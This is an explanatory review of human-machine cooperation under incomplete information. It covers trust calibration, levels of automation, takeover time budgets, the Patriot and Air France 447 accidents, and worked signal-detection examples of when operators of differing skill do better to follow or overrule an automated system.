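# Human-machine cooperation and trust when information is incomplete and operators differ in skill

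## What people and machines must know about each other to share a task

In human-machine cooperation, a person shares a task with a machine that can act without step-by-step instructions. Pilots have long worked this way with autopilots, and plant operators with automatic controllers; drivers, doctors, robot crews and programmers now do so too. Researchers draw on psychology and engineering to study who should decide what, when a person should follow the machine and when they should step in, and how each side can find out what the other can do. These questions are hard because neither side has all the information and operators differ greatly in skill.

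Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a tracked robot as it explored simulated tunnels that were new to both the robot and the people. The robot navigated on its own and built a three-dimensional map as it went. Each person's screen showed this map, the robot's planned route, camera images and a panel of status messages. The aim was to cover as much ground as possible before time ran out. The person could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

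When the robot stops against a wall, it may stay there for the rest of the mission or find a way round within seconds. An operator who steps in at once may use the only intervention on a robot that needed no help, while one who waits may lose time that the team cannot get back. The researchers counted the robot as stuck once it had spent ten seconds at the trouble spot, but participants differed on how long to wait. One waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". Another stepped in and later suspected that the robot would have returned to the efficient route if given a little more time.

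The person in this story is the *operator*, someone who works with, supervises or can override a machine. The robot is an *autonomous system*, a machine that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human command. *Trust* is the operator's expectation that the machine will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it, as the operator does by sitting still while the robot works at the wall. Trust and reliance often go together, but an operator with five other robots to look after may leave this one alone while doubting that it will get free.

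*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. *Over-reliance* is following the machine when the operator should not, such as leaving a wedged robot to grind its tracks until the mission ends. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the machine when the operator should follow it, such as sending a robot elsewhere when it was about to free itself.

### Four things that may be hidden

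The operator's best action at the wall depends on facts that nobody in the team can see in full. The most obvious is the state of the world, such as whether the passage ahead is open, how steep the slope is, and whether the side tunnel leads anywhere. The operator and the robot are each missing different parts of this information. The robot measures distances with a spinning laser, and the operator can follow those measurements only through the map. The operator, in turn, may recognise something in a camera picture that the robot's software has no category for. Problems can also be hard to notice. In one of the four tunnels, the planned failure was a bad choice at a junction, where the robot set off down a long tunnel it had already covered and left a shorter, unexplored one behind. Its cameras would have shown a robot driving normally, so only someone who had kept track of the map could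 have noticed the mistake.

A machine's reliability in a particular case can differ from its average record. A robot that does well in wide tunnels may do badly on slopes, and the operator sees at most its past results. The machine may also lack the information needed to estimate its reliability. If its sensors miss an obstacle, its estimate of its chances of getting past will be wrong, so a confidence figure on the screen would not be enough to show how reliable it is in that case.

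The machine cannot directly observe the person's trust or attention. An operator who sends no commands may be content and watching closely, or may be looking at another screen. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states that a machine has to estimate from what people do and report. The researchers fitted their model to data from 340 participants in a game-like task. Behaviour alone is ambiguous because people also rely on a machine when they doubt themselves. In a signal-detection experiment cited by Williams and colleagues, participants relied on the system even though they trusted it less than themselves. This contradicts a long-standing hypothesis that people take manual control whenever their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the machine.

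Operators have limited attention, and their trust in a machine guides where they direct it. According to *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019), a University of Michigan project description, an operator who trusts the machine too much leaves it running too long without checking it, while one who trusts it too little spends time supervising it that other tasks need.

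The person's skill is also hidden from the machine, and partly from the person. Jiang and colleagues sorted their participants into novices, intermediates and experienced operators only after the sessions, using the participants' own accounts of their background. The robot had no such information, and it played the same recorded movements for everyone up to the moment of intervention. Asking people how good they are may not help much, since the novices who rated their confidence in this study rated it about as high as the experienced operators did. Skill also rises with practice and falls without it, so a test on the first day goes out of date.

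*Partial observability* is the general name for this condition, in which a decision-maker sees only some of the facts that determine the outcome. A sensible decision-maker in that position does not pretend to know the missing facts and does not ignore them either. They hold a *belief*, which in this technical sense means a set of probabilities over the facts they cannot see, revised as evidence arrives. An operator might start out thinking that a stalled robot has a seven-in-ten chance of freeing itself. After ten seconds without movement that falls to perhaps five in ten, and when the robot backs up and turns its wheels it rises again. Such a belief can be entirely reasonable and the robot can still stay stuck. (Engineers who build this reasoning into machines mostly use a model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and it is the one that Williams and colleagues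 adapt.)

The four hidden things are hard to estimate separately, because evidence about one is usually also evidence about another. If the robot stays still for ten seconds, a tunnel may be blocked or the robot may be slow to plan its route, and the operator needs some knowledge of the robot to judge which is more likely. Likewise, if the robot asks for help and gets no answer, the operator may have judged the request unnecessary, may not have seen it, or may not know what to do. The robot should carry on in the first case, repeat the request more loudly in the second, and propose a specific action in the third.

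### Leftover tasks, misuse and calibration

The best-known early argument that automation can make the human part of a job harder comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). She considered factories and power plants where automatic controllers handled normal running while a human operator stood by for trouble. She observed that designers may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, and try to eliminate them by automating as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have planned any support.

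In practice, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. A *takeover* is the passing of control from machine to person, whether planned or sudden. Bainbridge thought people would do it badly, mainly because they would lack practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The fine timing this takes fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet takeovers tend to come when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual treatment, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also depends on practice, since people build it up by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the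 automated systems of the time relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and whose successors would never learn to.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. People who ran a plant manually might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who gets control in an emergency has had no time to do so and must act on very little information. The state of the world is therefore more hidden from a person who has been standing by than from one who has been in control all along.

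Bainbridge argued that people are also poor at monitoring automatic systems. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, and by the time a trend shows in the readings, the fault may be beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

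Her short paper draws on cases and other people's studies, and reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence she cites favours automation. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in a busier cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. She gives reasons to expect trouble from leaving a person in reserve, but doesn't establish how large the trouble is or where the benefits outweigh it.

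Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined terms for how people use automation and how that use goes wrong. *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1 per cent of normal cases, but only one case in a thousand is a fault, then about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is right that most of its warnings are false, but will also miss the real ones.

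Parasuraman and Riley's last category, *abuse*, is the automation of functions by designers, and its introduction by managers, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. These people may never operate the system themselves, but their decisions make the operator's role a by-product of what the machine does, much like Bainbridge's leftover tasks. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. When an operator misses a failure, the cause may therefore be an earlier decision about what to automate, which telling the operator to be more careful would not correct.

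Explaining why people misuse or disuse a machine requires some account of their state of mind. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), gives the most influential one, and the definition of trust given earlier is essentially theirs. Other researchers had used the word for a willingness to take a risk, or even for the act of taking it. The review separates these and places trust in a sequence in which a person's beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect this process, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on. Someone may trust an autopilot fully and still steer by hand because there is no time to engage it. Reliance alone is therefore weak evidence of trust, whether a researcher or a machine is judging it.

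The other half of their account concerns how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. In *overtrust* the trust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and in *distrust* it falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted their navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers, rejected them, and lost much of the benefit. Less trust would have helped on the ship but made matters worse in the mills, so they advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

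Because trust that is correct on average is not enough, Lee and See also distinguished calibration from *resolution*, how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and from *specificity*, whether that trust attaches to the right part of the machine at the right moment. Suppose the tunnel robot frees itself in 95 per cent of stalls on the flat and 50 per cent of stalls on slopes, and two stalls in three happen on the flat. Its overall rate is 80 per cent. An operator who expects 80 per cent everywhere is right on average but too impatient on the flat and too patient on slopes. This operator needs to know which kind of stall is happening, which a better display of the overall success rate would not show.

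Much of the review applies findings about trust between people to trust between people and machines. The review cautions that the two differ, for instance because a machine has no intentions of its own. Its framework is therefore most useful as a set of distinctions to use in experiments.

### Why a more reliable machine may not make a better team

The arguments above give reasons to doubt that improving the machine will improve the team. As failures become rarer, the operator has less reason to expect one and fewer chances to rehearse a response. The remaining failures may also become harder to notice, because the operator looks less often and a capable controller can mask a fault for longer. As the machine's failure rate falls, the share of failures that the operator catches and handles well may therefore fall too.

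A more reliable machine can lead to more harm if its operator becomes much less vigilant. Suppose a machine fails in ten of every thousand runs and the operator catches eight of those failures, so two do harm. Engineers then halve the failures to five. If the operator still catches four in five, only one does harm. But if the operator is out of practice, seldom looks and catches only two, three do harm, which is more than before the improvement. If failures fell to one in a thousand, missed failures alone could not make the team worse than it was originally, because even an operator who caught nothing would let through only one. A large gain in reliability can therefore outweigh a large loss of vigilance, unless the remaining failures are also more damaging, as they might be when a person takes over late and out of practice.

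Checking a machine takes time, so it makes sense to check less often when the machine seldom fails. *Complacency* means checking less often than the failure rate and the stakes warrant. How well people monitor also depends on what else they have to do. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several other jobs missed the failures of highly reliable automation, while people whose only job was to monitor caught nearly all of them.

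As a machine becomes more reliable, the person's ability to detect and handle its failures may decline fast enough to cancel part or all of the gain. Researchers can't test this claim from the machine's accuracy alone. They have to vary the machine's reliability, measure how many failures operators catch and how well they take over, and compare the whole team's results, including those when the machine is wrong.

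## How decisions are divided and handed over when time is short

The harm from a machine's failure depends partly on what the machine may do before a person agrees. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, described the possibilities on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, at level 9 only if its own rules call for a report, and at level 10 it leaves the person out altogether.

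A single level of automation describes most machines poorly, because a machine may gather nearly all the information but make very few of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor that flags an abnormal heart rhythm gathers information, and a program that suggests a diagnosis analyses it. Other software may recommend a drug, and an infusion pump may deliver it. A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and still leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or do the reverse.

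The tunnel robot that Jiang and colleagues used was highly automated in all four functions. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers should judge a proposed division of work first by its effects on the person, then by reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

### Consent, veto and report

Levels 5, 6 and 7 on the scale differ in what the machine does when the operator does not respond. At level 5 (consent), it does nothing until the operator approves. At level 6 (veto), it goes ahead when the time for a veto runs out. At level 7, it acts first and then reports, so the operator can only reverse the action or limit the damage.

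Suppose a controller detects signs that a pump is overheating while its operator is away from the desk. If the controller needs the operator's consent to stop the pump, the pump keeps running and may burn out. If the operator has only a veto, the pump stops when the time for a veto runs out, perhaps needlessly. If the controller can act first and report afterwards, the pump stops at once and the operator can restart it later. The last arrangement is best when a needless stop costs little and a burnt-out pump costs a lot. It would be a poor choice if stopping the pump ruined a batch of chemicals.

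A designer has to consider whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse, and whether the mistake could be undone. Requiring the operator's consent suits dangerous actions that can wait. The choice is hard when a wrong action is irreversible and a delay may also be fatal, as when an air-defence crew has to decide whether to fire at an approaching object. Neither acting nor waiting by default is safe then, and much depends on whether the operator can form a judgement in time.

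### Working out a time budget

A *time budget* is the time between a warning and the point where the machine can no longer cope or harm occurs. A person has to fit four things into it: noticing the warning, understanding the situation, deciding and acting. The spare time is

spare time = time until the last useful action − (notice + understand + decide + act)

The last chance to prevent harm usually comes some time before the harm itself. A car at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres a second, so if its sensors detect a blocked lane 233 metres ahead, it will reach the blockage in seven seconds at that speed. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 69 metres to stop. It would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so the driver must start braking within 4.9 seconds of the warning. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds has 2.2 seconds to spare, but one who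 needs three seconds to put down a phone and find the pedals, and another three to make sense of the road, brakes about a second too late.

The same calculation applies to a veto. Suppose a machine announces an action and waits ten seconds for an objection. The operator takes three seconds to look up from another screen, six to understand the proposal, two to decide and one to press the button. The objection comes after twelve seconds, two seconds too late. A fifteen-second wait would leave three seconds to spare, provided the machine could still prevent the harm if it started five seconds later. If the operator had six such machines, each making one proposal a minute, checking them all would take 72 seconds every minute, so some proposals would go through unread however long each machine waited.

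To use a right of veto, an operator needs enough time, grounds for a decision, an alternative course of action and a control that works. If the screen shows the machine's conclusion but not how it got there, even a careful operator can study it for a minute and learn nothing more. If any of these requirements is missing, the operator has no real veto, even if the arrangement satisfies a legal duty of human oversight. A right of consent can be just as ineffective, since an operator who never has a reason to refuse will approve everything after a short delay.

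### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the event itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, close to the faster driver's time in the braking example.

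Some of that spread comes from what the driver was doing. Comparing conditions within the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which matters because most experiments asked the same people to take over repeatedly, while a driver on the road may get the first real request after months without one. Warnings that used sound or vibration shortened takeover time by about 1.4 seconds compared with purely visual ones, though few experiments made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect.

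The time available also had a large effect on takeover time, which averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Drivers who have longer use some of the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A designer therefore cannot treat takeover time as a fixed part of the time available. Giving drivers less time will make them respond sooner, but they may skip looking around, and several of the experiments found fast responses that were also hazardous, with violent braking or steering.

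Another reason these averages are a poor guide to safety is that accidents come from the drivers who are slowest to respond, and the averages leave out anyone who did not respond at all. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where drivers can't be hurt in a crash. Zhang and colleagues state that manufacturers can't use their analysis to determine a safe time budget.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on vehicle control transitions. They define the *takeover buffer* as the time budget minus the takeover time, and they count a takeover only from the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. A negative buffer means that the automation disengages before the driver is ready. They expect a small positive buffer to work best, since drivers may treat a very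 early request as a false alarm, but they did not test this hypothesis.

Experiments on automated driving have recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over from the car. Many researchers have used seven, although the experiment that made this figure popular found that drivers still had a poor grasp of their surroundings after seven seconds. The recommendations also depend on the experimenters' goals. One team judged ten seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues favour adapting the time to the driver and the road. That seems sensible, but a car can give a longer warning only if it detects sooner that it is reaching its limits, and a sensor that fails suddenly may give no warning.

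Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers had reported from real roads. Those drivers may already have been watching the road, so we can't assume that someone watching a film would take over as quickly.

### What people lose when they only watch

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver can lack it even with both hands on the wheel, for example by not knowing where the nearest lorry is. Bainbridge had described how a standby operator arrives at an emergency without it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then the program failed. People with lower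 situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

The poor vigilance that Bainbridge described is one likely reason for the loss. Automation may also take away feedback, such as the feel of a control or the sound of an engine. And a person watching a machine choose an action can follow along without working out what is going on, which they would have to do to choose it themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought this shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause in their experiment. If they were right, telling operators to pay attention would only partly help.

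*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on drivers who supervise a partly automated car. Some experiments found a clear rise in glances away from the road, but researchers disagree about whether supervising causes an unsuitable mental workload or about the same workload as ordinary driving.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, examined whether the losses grow as a machine takes over more of the job. They gathered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if it automated a function to a higher level, or if it also took over a later function, such as choosing as well as analysing. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation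 and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from +1, where more automation always went with a better result, to −1, where it always went with a worse one.

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across eleven), though four of those eleven experiments showed no effect and two showed a rise. One of the two was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which people also reported a heavier workload with more automation. That paper examined intermediate levels as a way to keep operators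 involved, but Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation brought benefits without any cost.

They did find that the harm seemed to increase sharply when automation went from supporting analysis to supporting the choice of action. In the six experiments where the more automated system crossed that line, tau rose to 0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, the only ones with results for a return to manual work. Still, it fits the explanation that people stay aware by having to choose, and it supports the advice to keep the operator choosing at least some actions wherever a bad takeover would be serious.

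Because the method uses ranks, it can show that performance got better or worse but not by how much. Tau therefore can't be used to tell whether a small routine gain on every run outweighs a large loss after a rare breakdown. Also, most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. That is a good reason to be cautious about basing the design of a nuclear control room on a student experiment, but investigators have found much the same problems in accidents involving trained crews.

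### One minute at a missile battery

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery finds targets by radar and classifies them by how they fly. Its crew can fire the missiles themselves or let the system do so. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004.

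The operators' screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system had classified the Tornado this way because its flight path fitted criteria that covered such missiles from around the world, including many that Iraq was not known to have. The battery sent a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. The inquiry thought the aircraft's transponder had most likely lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew spoke to headquarters through another unit and lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were in the air.

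The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

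The crew had a minute, much longer than a driver gets, and the decision was formally theirs. But everything on the screen had come through the machine, and the missing reply to the radio query seemed to confirm the machine's classification. Without a link to the wider air picture, they might have learned little in another ten minutes except that the target was behaving like an aircraft. Waiting was also risky, because if the symbol had been right, the missile would have hit the battery.

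On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. American investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In January 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's displays, software and procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks and largely automatic operation, which made them a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than four thousand friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at least once. The task force recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

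### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes how ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier to rest. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

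One of the two co-pilots took the controls within seconds, an excellent takeover time by the standards of the driving experiments. He then pulled the nose up, and less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

The crew could see that the speeds were wrong and that the autopilot was off. They were flying at night, with no visible horizon. The cockpit screens listed several consequences of the fault, but there was no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and no display showed the angle at which the wings met the air. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the plane was still stalled, because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings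 became valid and the warning came back, so it must have been hard for the crew to learn from it.

The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and nobody survived. The speed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most, so for most of the descent the crew had valid speeds or could have regained them by lowering the nose.

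None of the three pilots was a beginner. The co-pilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft, the other co-pilot had 6,547, and the captain had 10,988. But neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude or for flying the aircraft by hand there, where it responds differently than it does near the ground. Their total hours therefore gave little idea of how ready they were for this takeover. A related problem is that pilots lose manual skill through long use of the autopilot.

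The Patriot crew had a clear but false understanding of the situation, and they received nothing to correct it in the minute available. The pilots, by contrast, noticed the trouble and acted immediately, but without a clear understanding of what was happening. A longer warning might have helped them, particularly if it had come while the captain was still in his seat. A link to the wider air picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew more than extra time.

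### Sending people the right number of cases

In both accidents an urgent decision reached people at a moment they had not chosen. A designer has more freedom when a machine handles a steady flow of separate cases, and can have the machine decide which cases to refer to a person and how many. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out how to do this when the person performs worse as more cases are referred.

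Their machine looks at a batch of radar contacts and gives each one a probability *p* of being hostile. It then compares two expected costs. In their experiment a missed hostile contact cost 12 points and a false alarm cost 8. If the machine decides alone, it takes the cheaper of two gambles: calling the contact harmless, at an expected cost of 12*p*, or calling it hostile, at 8(1 − *p*). If it refers the contact, the expected cost depends on how often the operator misses hostile contacts and raises false alarms at the current workload:

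cost of referring = 12*p* × (operator's miss rate) + 8(1 − *p*) × (operator's false-alarm rate)

The general version adds a cost for each referral, which was zero in the experiment. A case's *referral index* is the machine's cost minus the cost of referring. For any workload, the best policy is to refer the cases with the highest index. The machine calculates the total saving for each permitted workload and picks the one that saves the most.

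Participants had a decision tree, a fixed series of checks on speed, altitude and so on. Followed correctly, it caught 87 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of harmless ones. The machine's expected loss is highest when the probability that a contact is hostile (*p*) is 0.4. The loss is then 4.8 points whichever way the machine decides, compared with about 0.85 for an operator with time to follow the tree, so referring the contact cuts the expected loss by nearly four points. At *p* = 0.02, the machine's expected loss is only 0.24 points and the operator's is 0.39. Referring that contact would make the result worse, because even a careful operator sometimes flags a harmless one.

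Operators' accuracy falls quickly when they have more contacts than they can check. Each check took roughly 12 seconds, so a person could get through about ten contacts in a two-minute round, and the system classified the rest at random. On this simple model, an operator given 15 contacts would have caught about 75 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The machine's cruder decision tree caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 18 per cent, so it would have outperformed the operator at 15 contacts, though not at ten.

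Kaza and colleagues first measured accuracy at workloads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 contacts, using valid data from 18 people. They then compared two policies on 14 others, who each did 12 two-minute rounds under each policy, in random order. Every round began with 30 contacts. The *blind* policy always referred seven to the person, the calculated best fixed number, and picked them at random. The *optimal* policy picked contacts by their referral index and referred a varying number, rarely more than nine. Over 12 rounds, each person received 84 contacts under the blind policy and between 70 and 100 under the optimal one.

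The optimal policy had lower costs (*t* = 25.61), and the probability of so large a difference would be about 1.6 in a trillion if the policies were equally good. With 14 people, this *t* value means the advantage was very consistent from person to person, but it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The optimal policy cut costs by at least 15 per cent in computer simulations with 25 different settings, though these used a mathematical model instead of a real operator.

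Since both policies took account of workload, the experiment is stronger evidence for choosing the right cases than for varying their number from round to round. In the simulations, a third policy that chose cases by their index but kept the number constant did almost as well as the optimal one, and it may suit people better if an uneven workload tires them.

The researchers excluded anyone who had finished less than 55 per cent of their contacts, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. The accuracy figures that guided the referrals therefore come only from people who could keep up. For someone slower, nine contacts might already be too many, and a machine that relied on the group's figures would keep sending them.

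## When following an imperfect machine is the right choice

An operator who disagrees with a machine can decide whether to follow it by comparing expected losses, as Kaza and colleagues' machine did with its referrals. The right choice is the one with the lower expected loss, given what the operator can know at the time, even if it turns out badly. For example, people who leave a building because of a false fire alarm have usually decided well.

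*Signal detection theory* uses two rates to describe a person or machine that looks for threats. The *hit rate* is the share of threats detected, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases reported as threats. The chance that an alarm is true also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common threats are.

Suppose that threats occur in 5 per cent of cases, and that a machine detects 90 per cent of them but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases. The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm is how many times more likely it is when there is a threat than when there is none, here 90 ÷ 10 = 9. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this evidence on the odds:

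odds of a threat after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An alarm raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28, or about 32 per cent. About two in three alarms are therefore false, even though the machine classifies 90 per cent of all cases correctly.

Whether to act also depends on the costs. If *p* is the probability of a threat, the operator should act when

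*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, acting on an alarm and ignoring it are equally good when the probability of a threat, *p*, is 10 per cent. Here *p* is higher than that after an alarm, so someone with no other information should act on every alarm, even though most are false. But if only 1 per cent of cases were threats, *p* after an alarm would be about 8 per cent, and the same person should ignore the alarm.

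### An expert and a novice hear the same alarm

Operators usually have some information of their own. Suppose an expert detects 95 per cent of threats and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of harmless cases, while a novice detects 70 per cent and raises false alarms in 20 per cent. The machine sounds an alarm, but neither operator sees a threat when they check.

The expert sees nothing in 5 per cent of threats and 95 per cent of harmless cases, so seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio of 5/95, or 1/19. This lowers the odds of a threat from 9/19 to 9/361, a probability of about 2 per cent. The novice sees nothing in 30 per cent of threats and 80 per cent of harmless cases, so the ratio is 3/8 and the probability falls only to about 15 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, when both see nothing, the expert should overrule the alarm and the novice should follow it.

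In 20,000 cases there would be 1,000 threats, and the machine would raise 900 true alarms and 1,900 false ones. The table covers the alarms for which each operator sees nothing, with a penalty of one for a false alarm and nine for a miss.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 45 | 270 |
| Harmless cases | 1,805 | 1,520 |
| Probability of a threat | 2.4% | 15.1% |
| Cost of following all these alarms | 1,805 | 1,520 |
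| Cost of overruling them all | 405 | 2,430 |

An expert told to follow every alarm would lose 1,400 units more than necessary, and a novice told to trust their own eyes would lose 910 more. The novice's best policy may also be unpleasant to carry out, because about 85 per cent of the time the novice will see nothing, act anyway and find that nothing was there.

### Where the calculation breaks down

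Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the operator's errors and the machine's are independent, both when there is a threat and when there is none. They often aren't, because the same conditions may cause both to err. Suppose the expert's false alarms all occur in cases where the machine also raises one. When both report a threat, the chance that they are right is then 47 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if their errors were independent. The expert should still act if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad. The Patriot crew also lacked independent evidence.

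A machine's accuracy may also vary from case to case. Suppose that half the cases occur in clear weather, where the machine has a hit rate of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and half in rain, where the rates are 82 and 18 per cent. Its average rates are still 90 and 10 per cent. If the weather affects neither the operators' performance nor how common threats are, then in clear weather an alarm that the expert cannot confirm has a 12 per cent chance of being a real threat, and the expert should follow it. In rain, an alarm that the novice cannot confirm has a chance of about 8 per cent, and even the novice should overrule it. Both operators would make the wrong choice in these cases if they used the average rates.

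The calculation also does not help people who misjudge their own skill. A novice who believes they are as accurate as the expert will put the chance of a threat at 2 per cent and overrule an alarm they ought to follow. The confident novices in Jiang and colleagues' robot study suggest this is a realistic worry. An expert who is too modest makes the opposite mistake, which does even more harm in this example.

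Sometimes the operator has no way to tell the machine's good advice from its bad advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones, which a person may learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, the operator should always follow a machine that performs better than they do on average, and never follow one that performs worse. Judging each piece of advice separately is worth the effort only if some errors are systematic.

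### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

When the machine is silent, the operator has to decide whether that is reason enough to do nothing, or to stop looking. In the example, silence lowers the chance of a threat from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If a novice still thinks they see a threat, the chance is only 2 per cent, and they should follow the machine and do nothing. If an expert sees one, the chance is exactly 10 per cent, the point at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected loss.

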